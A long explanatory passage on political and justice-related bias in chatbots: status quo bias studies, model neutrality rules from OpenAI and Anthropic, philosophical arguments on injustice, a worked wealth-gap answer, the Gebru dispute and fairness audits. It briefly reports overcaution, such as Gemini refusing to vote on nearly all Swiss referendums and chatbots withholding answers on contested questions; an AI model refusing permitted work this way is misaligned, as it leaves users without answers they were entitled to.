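A model can also favour existing arrangements, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested for it in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They focused mainly on climate policy but included equality among their topics.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of the test dilemmas, which has two versions. In the first, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. In the second, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

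The researchers wrote 24 base dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. They gave the resulting 4,800 prompts to six chatbots and collected 28,800 responses. Another AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

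The chatbots advised going ahead with a plan about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. These are averages over all four topics, so the effect for equality alone could be larger or smaller. Two newer models showed the same pattern. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in separate tests about recipes and home heating, so the bias may not affect every kind of advice.

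One rival explanation is that models tend to answer "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models answered "no" even when a question was reworded so that the equivalent answer was "yes". In the turbine example, a model that always said no would reject the pause and then reject its repeal. But the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes models saying "yes" to proceeding with existing plans 70 per cent of the time, which a habit of saying no could not explain. Asking both whether to keep each existing policy and whether to repeal it would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

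A preference for existing policy can also be reasonable. Someone has already paid to set the policy up, people have planned around it, and repeal has its own costs. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that several status quo and default effects were small when the prompts explained that the label was random and switching was free. This suggests that models sometimes treat an arrangement's existence as a sign that it has advantages, although that study used different tasks.

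That inference is risky when critics call the arrangement itself unjust. Homeowners near Sandy's mall have also made plans around the zoning rules. Changing the rules would disrupt those plans, but that doesn't show the rules are fair to her.

People have the same bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Those who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. Which description they read affected their ratings more than whether they regularly cycled or drove. A chatbot may well have learned the bias from human-written text.

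### Why the odds ratio is 7.5

The Waterloo researchers also report that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) misreads these odds as probability when it describes the models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. The probability was only about twice as high, at 70 per cent compared with 34 per cent.

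Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The overall percentages give:

existing plans: 0.70 / 0.30 ≈ 2.33

new plans: 0.34 / 0.66 ≈ 0.52

odds ratio: 2.33 / 0.52 ≈ 4.5

The reported ratio is higher than 4.5, probably because it comes from a regression that compares similar dilemmas with each other instead of pooling them all. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose half the dilemmas involve a small sacrifice and half a large one, and the chatbots advise going ahead at these rates:

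| | New plan | Existing plan | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sacrifice | 57% | 91% | about 7.5 |
| Large sacrifice | 11% | 48% | about 7.5 |
| All dilemmas | 34% | about 70% | about 4.5 |

The odds ratio is about 7.5 for each kind of dilemma but much lower for all of them together, because averaging probabilities over cases with very different starting points pulls the odds ratio towards 1.

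ScholarPeer reports that 6.2 per cent of the variation came from differences between chatbots. Researchers usually get such a figure from a multilevel regression, which gives each chatbot its own starting point. But by a standard approximation, differences of that size would only reduce a ratio of 7.5 to about 7. If this explanation is right, most of the gap comes from differences between the dilemmas, such as the size of the sacrifice. How unclear responses were treated could also have contributed. In any case, the percentages are easier to interpret, and by that measure an existing plan got about twice as much support as a new one.

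### Left-leaning arguments and cautious votes

A model could argue for left-wing positions and still favour existing policy, because judging what would be fair is different from advising someone to change a law. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) offers the best evidence that some models do both. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused to vote on nearly all of them, leaving eight models.

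In the referendums, most models agreed more with centrist and centre-right parties than with the left. On the questionnaire, they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but in the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok voted yes in 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral in 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have opposed change more than they opposed either side.

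Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills. Left-wing Swiss parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less even if its politics stay the same. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it fits the other six models less well because they voted yes about as often as no. The questionnaire was also fairly specific, since one item asked about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

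Some models may also have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 97.9 per cent of the referendums. Centrist parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so memorisation could explain the shift towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that it could not. He found no significant drop in agreement with the majority on votes held after a model's release, which is some evidence against memorisation, but two of the models had only eight such votes each.

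A preference for existing policy can favor the left as well as the right. If a government proposes to abolish a housing subsidy, a model with this preference will defend the subsidy and look left-wing. On American slant tests, the usual left-wing answer supports some existing policies, such as birthright citizenship, and opposes others, such as the death penalty. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, so a preference for existing policy can't explain all of their left-leaning answers.

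Researchers could measure both tendencies at once by asking the same model about left-wing and right-wing policies, describing each policy as new in some prompts and as existing law in others. Suppose the model supports left-wing policies 80 per cent of the time when they exist and 45 per cent when they are new, and right-wing policies 60 per cent of the time when they exist and 25 per cent when they are new (these numbers are also invented). It would have a left-wing slant of 20 points and a preference for existing policy of 35 points. It would therefore support an existing right-wing policy more often than a new left-wing one.

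For disadvantaged groups, the preference for existing policy could matter more than the slant. A chatbot might correctly tell Sandy that zoning rules keep apartments away from her job, then advise a city councillor to leave the rules alone. Environmental Health News' *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarises a study in which four earlier chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions to environmental problems and played down social justice. Training a model to sound neutral may not fix this. When Westwood's team told models to be neutral, raters saw less slant, but Harrison notes that neutral answers could inadvertently reinforce the status quo.

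## Whether a neutral assistant may call an inequality unjust

If neutral answers can reinforce the status quo, as Harrison warns, developers have to decide what neutrality requires when a user asks whether an inequality is unjust. They generally want their models to state facts plainly and avoid taking sides on moral questions that divide people. Philosophers disagree about whether such restraint is neutral, and some argue that an inequality nobody intended cannot be unjust.

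### Developers' rules on contested questions

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the rules now rest on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its guidance on style but kept a strong default that models should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses they would like to hear it.

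Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that context alone can override some of the Spec's defaults, while others change only on explicit request. Objectivity is in the second group. A user who types "Argue that the racial wealth gap is unjust" should get the argument. But the assistant should not agree with a user just because they sound angry about the gap, as the therapist was about menopause care.

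OpenAI does not regard avoiding a subject as objective. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec already included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "No topic is off limits", which Mowshowitz listed at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* presented that version as a defence of intellectual freedom, and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes it as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

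Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on every side of a dispute. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If a user asks for its opinion, it may politely decline. Anthropic adds that this does not excuse false balance. The restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people would rather not hear it.

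Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. On contested questions, though, the two companies want much the same thing, and both leave the model to work out which questions are contested. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. A question about racial inequality is difficult because it mixes facts that historians have settled with moral judgements that divide the public. The Spec also sets out aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

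### The case for reticence

The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known philosophical case for restraint in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality however carefully they think, because the evidence is complicated, they weigh it differently and they have had different experiences. When they settle fundamental political questions together, they should therefore offer *public reasons*, which others can accept without sharing their religion or philosophy. A senator who wants to extend the right to vote can appeal to equal citizenship but should not rely on scripture alone.

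Rawls's duty to offer public reasons gives a chatbot only limited grounds for silence about injustice. He intended the duty for judges, legislators, candidates and citizens voting on fundamental questions. He exempted discussion in universities, churches and clubs, and most conversations with a chatbot are more like those discussions than like a court judgment. Public reasons also include appeals to justice, such as equal liberty and fair opportunity. Rawls thought it much easier to tell whether a society protects basic liberties than whether its economic inequalities are just. A chatbot that followed him could condemn slavery without hesitation but would be more careful about calling a gap in wealth unjust.

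The number of people who use a chatbot is another reason for care. A newspaper columnist who calls the wealth gap unjust competes with columnists who disagree, but a chatbot may give millions of people the same verdict in private, with nobody there to object. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that conflicts between values sharpen as a system reaches more places and a more varied public. A system can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve other people badly, so LaCroix thinks it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without asking for whom.

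But scale is also a reason to worry about reticence, because a chatbot that never mentions justice may affect what millions of people think is worth asking about. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities a system affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. Similarly, the people with the most at stake in how a chatbot describes poverty had little say in which descriptions its developer counts as neutral.

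OpenAI does not want its models to act on their own view of what is good for society because, it argued in March 2026, the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." That is a good reason for a private company to be modest. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) also listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals. A company can sincerely have both motives, but fear of bad publicity gives users no reason to think the company's reticence is good for them.

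### The case for naming injustice

Critics reply that silence favours whoever benefits from the status quo. If a tenant asks whether her eviction was unjust and the chatbot only sets out both sides, the eviction stands and she has no more reason to contest it than before. But under the same rule, the chatbot also withholds verdicts that would please conservatives. A white employee who asks whether his company's diversity programme is unjust will get both sides too, which helps the programme's defenders. The critics' argument is much stronger when the chatbot withholds facts as well as the verdict, because a tenant who learns that her landlord needed a court order and didn't have one can judge the eviction herself.

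In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005), the Jamaican philosopher Charles Mills objected that philosophers writing about justice usually describe a society of free and equal people who mostly follow just rules, and say little about conquest, slavery or the subordination of women. Someone who starts from that picture will tend to see racism as an occasional departure from a fair system. Mills had argued in *The Racial Contract* (1997) that many modern states really rested on an agreement among white people to dominate everyone else.

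Rawls answered that people need to know what a just society would be like before they can tell which departures from it matter most. The philosopher Tommie Shelby has added that Rawls's own principle of fair opportunity condemns the lasting effects of racism. Whoever is right about Rawls, Mills's criticism applies well to some chatbot replies. Explaining the wealth gap by saying that "some groups have faced challenges" implies that the competition was fair and those groups were unlucky. A more accurate reply would describe what lenders, employers and legislators did. Mills would certainly have wanted a moral verdict as well, but a chatbot can give that description without one.

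Another argument comes from Miranda Fricker's idea of *hermeneutical injustice*. People need concepts to make sense of what happens to them, and some groups have had little part in forming the concepts that everybody uses. Fricker calls it a hermeneutical injustice when this leaves a gap that keeps someone from understanding or explaining an important part of their own life.

Her main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A professor kept groping her and rubbing against her, and the stress made her ill. She left the job and applied for unemployment benefits. The form asked why she had left. She had no name for what had happened, so she wrote that it was for personal reasons. The officials refused her claim. When she described the experience to a group of women, they found that each of them had a similar story, and they settled on the phrase "sexual harassment"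 to describe it.

A chatbot user today may be in Wood's position with a different experience. Suppose a woman writes that she earns too much for a housing subsidy but too little to afford a flat, and concludes that she must have managed her life badly. The idea of structural injustice would give her another way to understand her situation. Withholding that idea would also fit badly with OpenAI's commitment to human agency, which Newsroom America reports as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

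A concept can also mislead, because a chatbot that turns to social theory could miss a simpler problem the woman may have, such as an error in her subsidy application. Fricker's argument also doesn't require the chatbot to tell her that she is a victim of injustice. The chatbot could explain that some philosophers use the term for situations like hers and others reject it. Wood, too, needed a phrase more than she needed an official to agree with her, although "sexual harassment" has never been a morally neutral description.

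### Whether an outcome nobody designed can be unjust

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that the phrase "social justice" had no meaning in a market society. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he argued that only human conduct can be just or unjust. In a market, millions of people make decisions for their own reasons, and nobody decides what each will end up with. In his view, calling the result unjust is therefore the same kind of mistake as calling a drought unjust. Hayek compared the market to a game, in which players can demand fair rules and honest play but cannot complain that the result is unfair to the loser. He accepted that many market outcomes would be very unjust if someone had deliberately arranged them.

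Hayek supported a government-provided minimum income for people who cannot earn one. But he feared a government that tried to give everyone what they deserve, because it would have to direct what individuals do.

Young's account contains an answer to Hayek. People make the rules of a housing market and can change them, unlike the weather. They can also foresee that certain rules will leave people like Sandy without a home. If they keep those rules anyway, their conduct can be judged, even though no one meant to harm her. The government could also change a zoning rule without deciding what Sandy deserves. Hayek could reply that foreseeing that some people will lose out is different from wronging them, since any set of rules will leave someone worse off than another set would.

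This dispute makes it hard for a chatbot to find neutral words. It sides with Young if it calls Sandy's situation unjust, and with Hayek if it calls the situation a misfortune. It can avoid both words by describing the housing shortage and the rules behind it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the justice of a distribution depends on how people came to hold what they have, not on how much each person has. He asked readers to start with whatever distribution they consider just, then imagine that a million fans each choose to pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. If everyone was entitled to their money and gave it to him freely, Nozick saw no injustice in the resulting inequality.

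Nozick's theory has principles for acquiring things nobody owns, for transferring them, and for rectifying breaches of the first two principles. A person who holds stolen goods is not entitled to them, and neither is someone who inherits them from the thief. Nozick accepted that the world contains many such holdings and that rectifying them might require a more extensive state for a time. He suggested, as a rough rule of thumb, that a society might arrange itself to benefit its worst-off group, because victims of past injustice and their descendants are likely to be in that group.

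So Nozick's principle condemns American slavery, in which owners took people's labour by force, and it may condemn part of the inequality that followed. Calculating how much would require knowing what people would have earned, saved and left to their children if no one had enslaved them. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that a historical claim can weaken as circumstances change, for instance when people born long after a theft have built their lives around what they hold. But the debate is then about how much the past still matters, so someone who shares Nozick's view cannot dismiss a claim of racial injustice simply by pointing out that today's transactions are voluntary.

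### Could a model without a social position judge more fairly?

People tend to find the rules that benefit them fair. Rawls tried to deal with this through a thought experiment, the *original position*, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. In *Justice After Identity*, a draft from October 2026, W. Russell Neuman asks whether a language model might come closer to this impartiality than a person can. A rich man cannot forget a lifetime of being rich, whereas a model has no inheritance, skin colour or childhood and learned from text by many kinds of people. Neuman suggests that a model might approach impartiality by combining identities rather than removing them as Rawls did, in what he calls a "view from everywhere".

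Neuman does not claim that models have achieved this. A model that sounds impartial may be reasoning as Rawls proposed, but it may also be averaging its training text, echoing the educated English-speaking institutions that produced much of it, or repeating language that later training rewarded. All four could produce the same paragraph, so he proposes experiments with invented societies. The groups have unfamiliar names, such as Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model cannot rely on a familiar political script.

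The following numbers are invented, and show what such an experiment could detect. A society of 100 people has to choose between two policies:

| | 60 Orins | 30 Belans | 10 Taves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | $50,000 each | $40,000 each | $10,000 each | $43,000 |
| Policy B | $44,000 each | $38,000 each | $20,000 each | $39,800 |

Rawls gave priority to the worst off, so he would favour policy B, which doubles the Taves' income. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of becoming anyone, who picks whatever gives the highest expected welfare. If welfare rises in step with income, that chooser would prefer policy A. (If an extra dollar is worth much more to the poor, Harsanyi's chooser might also prefer B, so researchers would have to state each group's welfare as well as its income.)

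The researchers would then keep the numbers and change the names. If the model chooses B for the Taves but A when the poorest group is white and the richest is Black, it is responding to labels. Neuman considers this reversal especially revealing. Comparing models before and after alignment training would help show where any preference came from. Neuman announces data on human and model judgements in his abstract, but the draft contains no results. Some models have already failed a simpler version of the test. In the urn game, Luna treated identical reports differently when only the description of the reporter changed.

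Neuman's idea also faces the philosophical objection that social position can be a source of knowledge. Feminist philosophers such as Sandra Harding call this standpoint theory. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gives the example of Black women who worked as servants in white homes. They saw how white families lived and heard how they talked, while their employers knew very little about the women. Standpoint theorists claim that oppression puts certain facts in front of people, who can come to understand those facts by thinking and talking about them together. They do not usually claim that oppression automatically makes people wise.

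A model could gain some of that knowledge from what those women wrote. Neuman counts this in the model's favour, since no single philosopher has lived so many lives. But a model can learn only from experiences that somebody recorded. A model trained only on text from before 1975 would have encountered many accounts of women who left their jobs "for personal reasons", and would probably have accepted that explanation. *Justice After Identity* also acknowledges that marginalised groups often appear in the surviving text only through outsiders' descriptions.

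But knowing about a dispute and judging it fairly are different abilities. A retired referee may judge a foul better than the player who felt it, provided she listens to the player. A model might be useful in that role, for example by checking whether a city applies the same standard to two neighbourhoods. It could not replace residents' own accounts, and Neuman agrees that a government does not consult a community by asking a model what the community would say.

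### Answering a question about the wealth gap

Suppose a user asks, "Why do Black Americans hold less wealth than white Americans?" A chatbot that followed both companies' rules might answer:

> In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, the median white family had about $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $44,900. Much of the gap has historical roots. Slavery kept most Black Americans from owning anything until the 1860s, and for a century afterwards laws, employers and lenders shut many out of good jobs and home loans, so they had less to leave to their children. Black households also have lower incomes today, partly because some employers still discriminate. Differences in age, marriage and education matter too, though researchers disagree about how much they matter and how far this history explains them. Slavery and legal segregation were grave injustices. Whether today's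 gap is unjust, and what anyone should do about it, also depends on what you think justice requires. I can set out the main views if you like.

**The size of the gap.** The opening sentence is a disparity claim, and the survey settles it to within sampling error. In 2022, the median white family had just over six times as much wealth as the median Black family, down from nearly eight times in 2019, because Black families' median wealth grew faster. Over the same period, the difference in dollars rose by about $50,000 after inflation, to $240,100. A chatbot that reported only one of these changes would be accurate but could still mislead the user. The Federal Reserve repeats the survey every three years, so a chatbot should give the year and check for newer results.

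The claim that slavery and segregation reduced Black wealth is causal, and the evidence for it is overwhelming. In 1860, Americans held nearly four million people in slavery, about nine in ten of the country's Black population. *Wealth of Two Nations* (2024), by the economists Ellora Derenoncourt, Chi Hyun Kim and colleagues, estimates that white Americans then had nearly 60 times as much wealth per person as Black Americans. The ratio had fallen to about 10 to 1 by 1920. The paper calculates that a gap would remain today even if both groups had saved at the same rate and earned the same returns since emancipation.

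A wealth gap can outlast the conditions that produced it. Suppose two families each save $5,000 a year and earn 4 per cent on their savings after inflation, but one starts with nothing and the other with a $100,000 inheritance. After 30 years, the first has about $280,000 and the second about $605,000. The gap has more than tripled, although both families behaved identically. In the Federal Reserve's 2019 survey, about 30 per cent of white families and 10 per cent of Black families reported having received an inheritance or a large gift.

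The Census Bureau put median household income in 2024 at about $92,500 for non-Hispanic white households and $56,000 for Black ones. This ratio of roughly 1.7 to 1 is far smaller than the ratio for wealth, so current income cannot fully explain the wealth gap. The best evidence of discrimination comes from experiments. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies and reported in 2022 that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. This shows that some large employers discriminated, but not how much of the wealth gap their discrimination caused.

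Conservatives often stress marriage when explaining the racial wealth gap, and they have a point, because married couples tend to hold more wealth and Black adults are less likely to be married. White Americans are also older on average and have had longer to save. But it is hard to decide what counts as a separate cause. If poor job prospects or high rates of imprisonment make marriage less common, then marriage is partly one of the ways they affect wealth. Reasonable economists give different estimates of each factor's share, so a chatbot that offered a single percentage would be claiming too much.

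A neutral assistant can say that slavery and legal segregation were grave injustices, even though this is a moral claim. Treating the question as open would be false balance, since Rawls, Nozick and Mills agree on the answer for different reasons. Hayek had strong reason to agree too, because he wanted the law to apply equally to everyone. His objection to the concept of social justice does not apply here, since the laws in question were deliberate human acts.

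The agreement ends when people judge the present. Hayek's followers would condemn the old laws and any employer who breaks the rules today, but not the gap itself. Nozick's followers would ask how much of today's wealth descends from theft and coercion. Young's would ask whether ordinary practices still hold Black families back and who has the power to change them. People who think justice requires only that institutions treat everyone alike now would want only to stop discrimination in hiring.

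Evidence still matters to these verdicts. Rawls's principle of fair opportunity requires that children with the same talent and ambition have similar prospects whatever their background. In *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States* (2020), Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and colleagues reported that in 99 per cent of neighbourhoods, Black boys grow up to earn less than white boys whose parents had the same income. They found little such difference among girls. A follower of Rawls should find the result for boys troubling. On Hayek's view, it does not show an injustice unless someone can trace the difference to unfair conduct.

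Economists can estimate how much a savings account for every poor child, or a payment to the descendants of enslaved people, would narrow the gap, but they can't use the same methods to determine who ought to pay. The answer above leaves out remedies because the user asked only about causes.

If the user goes on to ask, "So is it unjust?", the chatbot can state conditional claims instead of giving a verdict or refusing. An expert could check claims such as "If people may not keep what came from theft, as Nozick held, then part of the gap is probably unjust" and "If only deliberate acts can be unjust, as Hayek held, then the injustice lies in the laws and the discrimination, not in the gap." These tell the user what the verdict depends on. But a chatbot can also use them to avoid ever answering, and the user may want a shorter reply. The user can then ask for the best argument on one side,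 which OpenAI's rules allow the model to give.

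## How researchers, companies and public bodies received the critics

A chatbot's account of the wealth gap depends partly on whose writing its model was trained on. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that models trained on huge collections of web text would repeat the views of dominant groups. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team when they wrote the first draft. People still argue about the paper, which appeared twenty months before ChatGPT.

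### The argument about training text

Bender and colleagues describe how text collected from the web, despite its size, leaves out some people's writing. Young people and people in rich countries are more likely to be online. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some people off the big sites. Some of them write elsewhere, as older people do on blogs about age discrimination, but the programs that collect web pages are less likely to find a blog that few other sites link to. Developers also filter what they collect. The makers of one well-known dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which would also have removed pages by and for gay and transgender people.

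Small losses at each step add up. In an invented example, suppose a group makes up half the population, and its writing is 80 per cent as likely as everyone else's to survive each of four steps. Its writing is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, times as likely to reach the model, and the group supplies 0.41/1.41, or about 29 per cent, of the text. This can happen without anyone at any step intending it, as in the housing market in Young's story about Sandy.

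Bender and colleagues also warned of "value-lock", in which a model preserves the attitudes of the time when its training text was written. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors added and updated articles about earlier police shootings, and a model trained before then would have missed those changes. Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That prediction now looks wrong, since companies release new models several times a year and many chatbots can search the web. But if journalists ignored a protest, models still have little text about it to learn from or search.

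Their remedy was documentation. Developers should budget for it from the start, and collect only as much text as they can describe properly.

### The dispute at Google

According to Fortune (2020), Google and Gebru agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper after she and her co-authors had submitted it to a conference. They disagree about why it asked and how she came to leave.

Gebru gave her account in an email to colleagues, which Platformer reproduced in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had told the company's publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. A week before her holiday, her manager's manager called a meeting at short notice and told her to retract it. When she asked who had objected and why, she was told only that her manager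 could read her a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed response and got no answer. She also urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, arguing that nobody at Google was accountable for the results.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that the team had submitted it without waiting for their comments. The reviewers then decided that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru wrote that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her the names of everyone Dean had consulted. Google refused the conditions and accepted what Dean called her resignation.

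Gebru says Google fired her. Karen Hao's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that Gebru had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email access before she returned. Both accounts include a conditional offer to leave. But Google chose the date, and Platformer reports that it also objected to an email she had sent as inconsistent with what it expected of a manager, so "resigned" is at best an incomplete description.

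Dean's criticism of the scholarship is a weak reason for withdrawing the paper. The draft had 128 references, and Bender said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. Authors can usually add missing references in revision, and the published version does discuss smaller and more efficient models. Dean could fairly answer that submitting the paper a day after sharing it left no time for revision.

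More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest within days. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, whom the paper lists as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and accused her of taking confidential files. According to DeepLearning.AI's page on *Timnit Gebru*, Google put a new centre for responsible AI under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. An earlier protest achieved more. In 2018, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), over 4,000 employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. One difference is that Google could do without one contract, but it was already using a language model in its search engine.

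### What others adopted, ignored and disputed

Researchers widely accepted the critics' point about dominant views in training text. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares GPT-3's training text, about 93 per cent English, with the web of 2021, about 45 per cent English. The figures come from different years and methods, but a gap that large supports the claim that developers' choices narrowed an already unrepresentative source.

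*Position* (2026) extends the argument to "model collapse", the loss of quality in models trained on text that other models wrote. It argues that each generation will favour dominant views more strongly and lose rarer ones. For example, if a view appears in one text out of 200, a model that reproduces this rate exactly still has about a 37 per cent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) of omitting the view from all of 200 new texts. A second model trained only on those texts could not learn it. Developers can reduce this risk by continuing to include human writing in the training data.

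Documentation of training data improved somewhat. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, though legislators wanted this largely to help copyright holders. Developers ignored the critics' advice to collect only what they could document. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), about 50 times as many as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

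The most disputed claim is the one in the title, that language models are "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to how often they occur together, without any grasp of meaning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues against a strong version of this view, in which such statistics ultimately explain everything a model does. It presents evidence from tasks resembling invented languages that models form abstractions based on meaning. But the argument about training text doesn't depend on this dispute, because a model that understood its training text could still learn a one-sided account of poverty from it.

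### OpenAI's study of users' names

Companies found it easier to measure whether a model treated users differently than to measure whose views it reflected. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's models answered the same message differently depending on the user's first name. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15 per cent of chats. The researchers collected 1.1 million real prompts covering 66 common tasks, generated replies for users with different names, and had GPT-4o judge whether differences between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype.

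One user had asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Sending Ashley the projects for children and Anthony the ones about circuits would fit a stereotype, but replies also vary by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype:

net rate = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

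Suppose women get the childhood projects 50 per cent of the time and men 5 per cent. A stereotyped pair then has probability 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 and a reversed pair 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the net rate is the difference, 0.45. If both groups got the childhood projects half the time, each probability would be 0.25 and the net rate would be zero.

On random English prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent in all six models. It was highest for requests to write a story, at over 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1 per cent for the others. Across the tasks compared, four models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning, a stage of alignment training that rewards preferred answers. The results for race are less reliable because GPT-4o's judgements matched people's less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons between Black and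 white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names.

OpenAI added internal tests because of the study. But the study replaced the question of what models say with the question of whether they say the same thing to everyone. ChatGPT would have earned a perfect score if it had given the same thin answer to the therapist's question about menopause whether the user was named Ashley or Anthony. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, a chatbot that never responds has no name bias.

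The method also misses differences that a name doesn't signal. The researchers did not vary income, and they acknowledge that groups write in different styles and about different subjects. A tenant facing eviction may get a poor answer to a question that a homeowner never asks. Bender and colleagues had warned that auditors must decide in advance which social categories matter and usually start with those that American law protects, as the researchers largely did here. OpenAI could use the same kind of data to find questions about rent, wages or illness and record whether the replies mention any social cause.

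### Whether the injustice in benchmarks is avoidable

In August 2026, Branford and Kraft extended the structural criticism to the tests themselves. They applied four of Young's five "faces" of oppression to AI benchmarks, leaving out violence. *Exploitation* occurs when researchers everywhere work to raise scores and a few rich companies collect most of the benefit. *Marginalisation* affects researchers who cannot afford to compete or who work on languages that prominent benchmarks neglect. *Powerlessness* affects users and regulators who have to rely on scores they can't check. *Cultural imperialism* means treating one group's knowledge as universal, as when a test of general knowledge consists mostly of questions about the West.

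Some of the critics' evidence is strong. A review they cite found that more than half of 445 language-model benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. The critics also point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and that OpenAI and the test's makers kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test.

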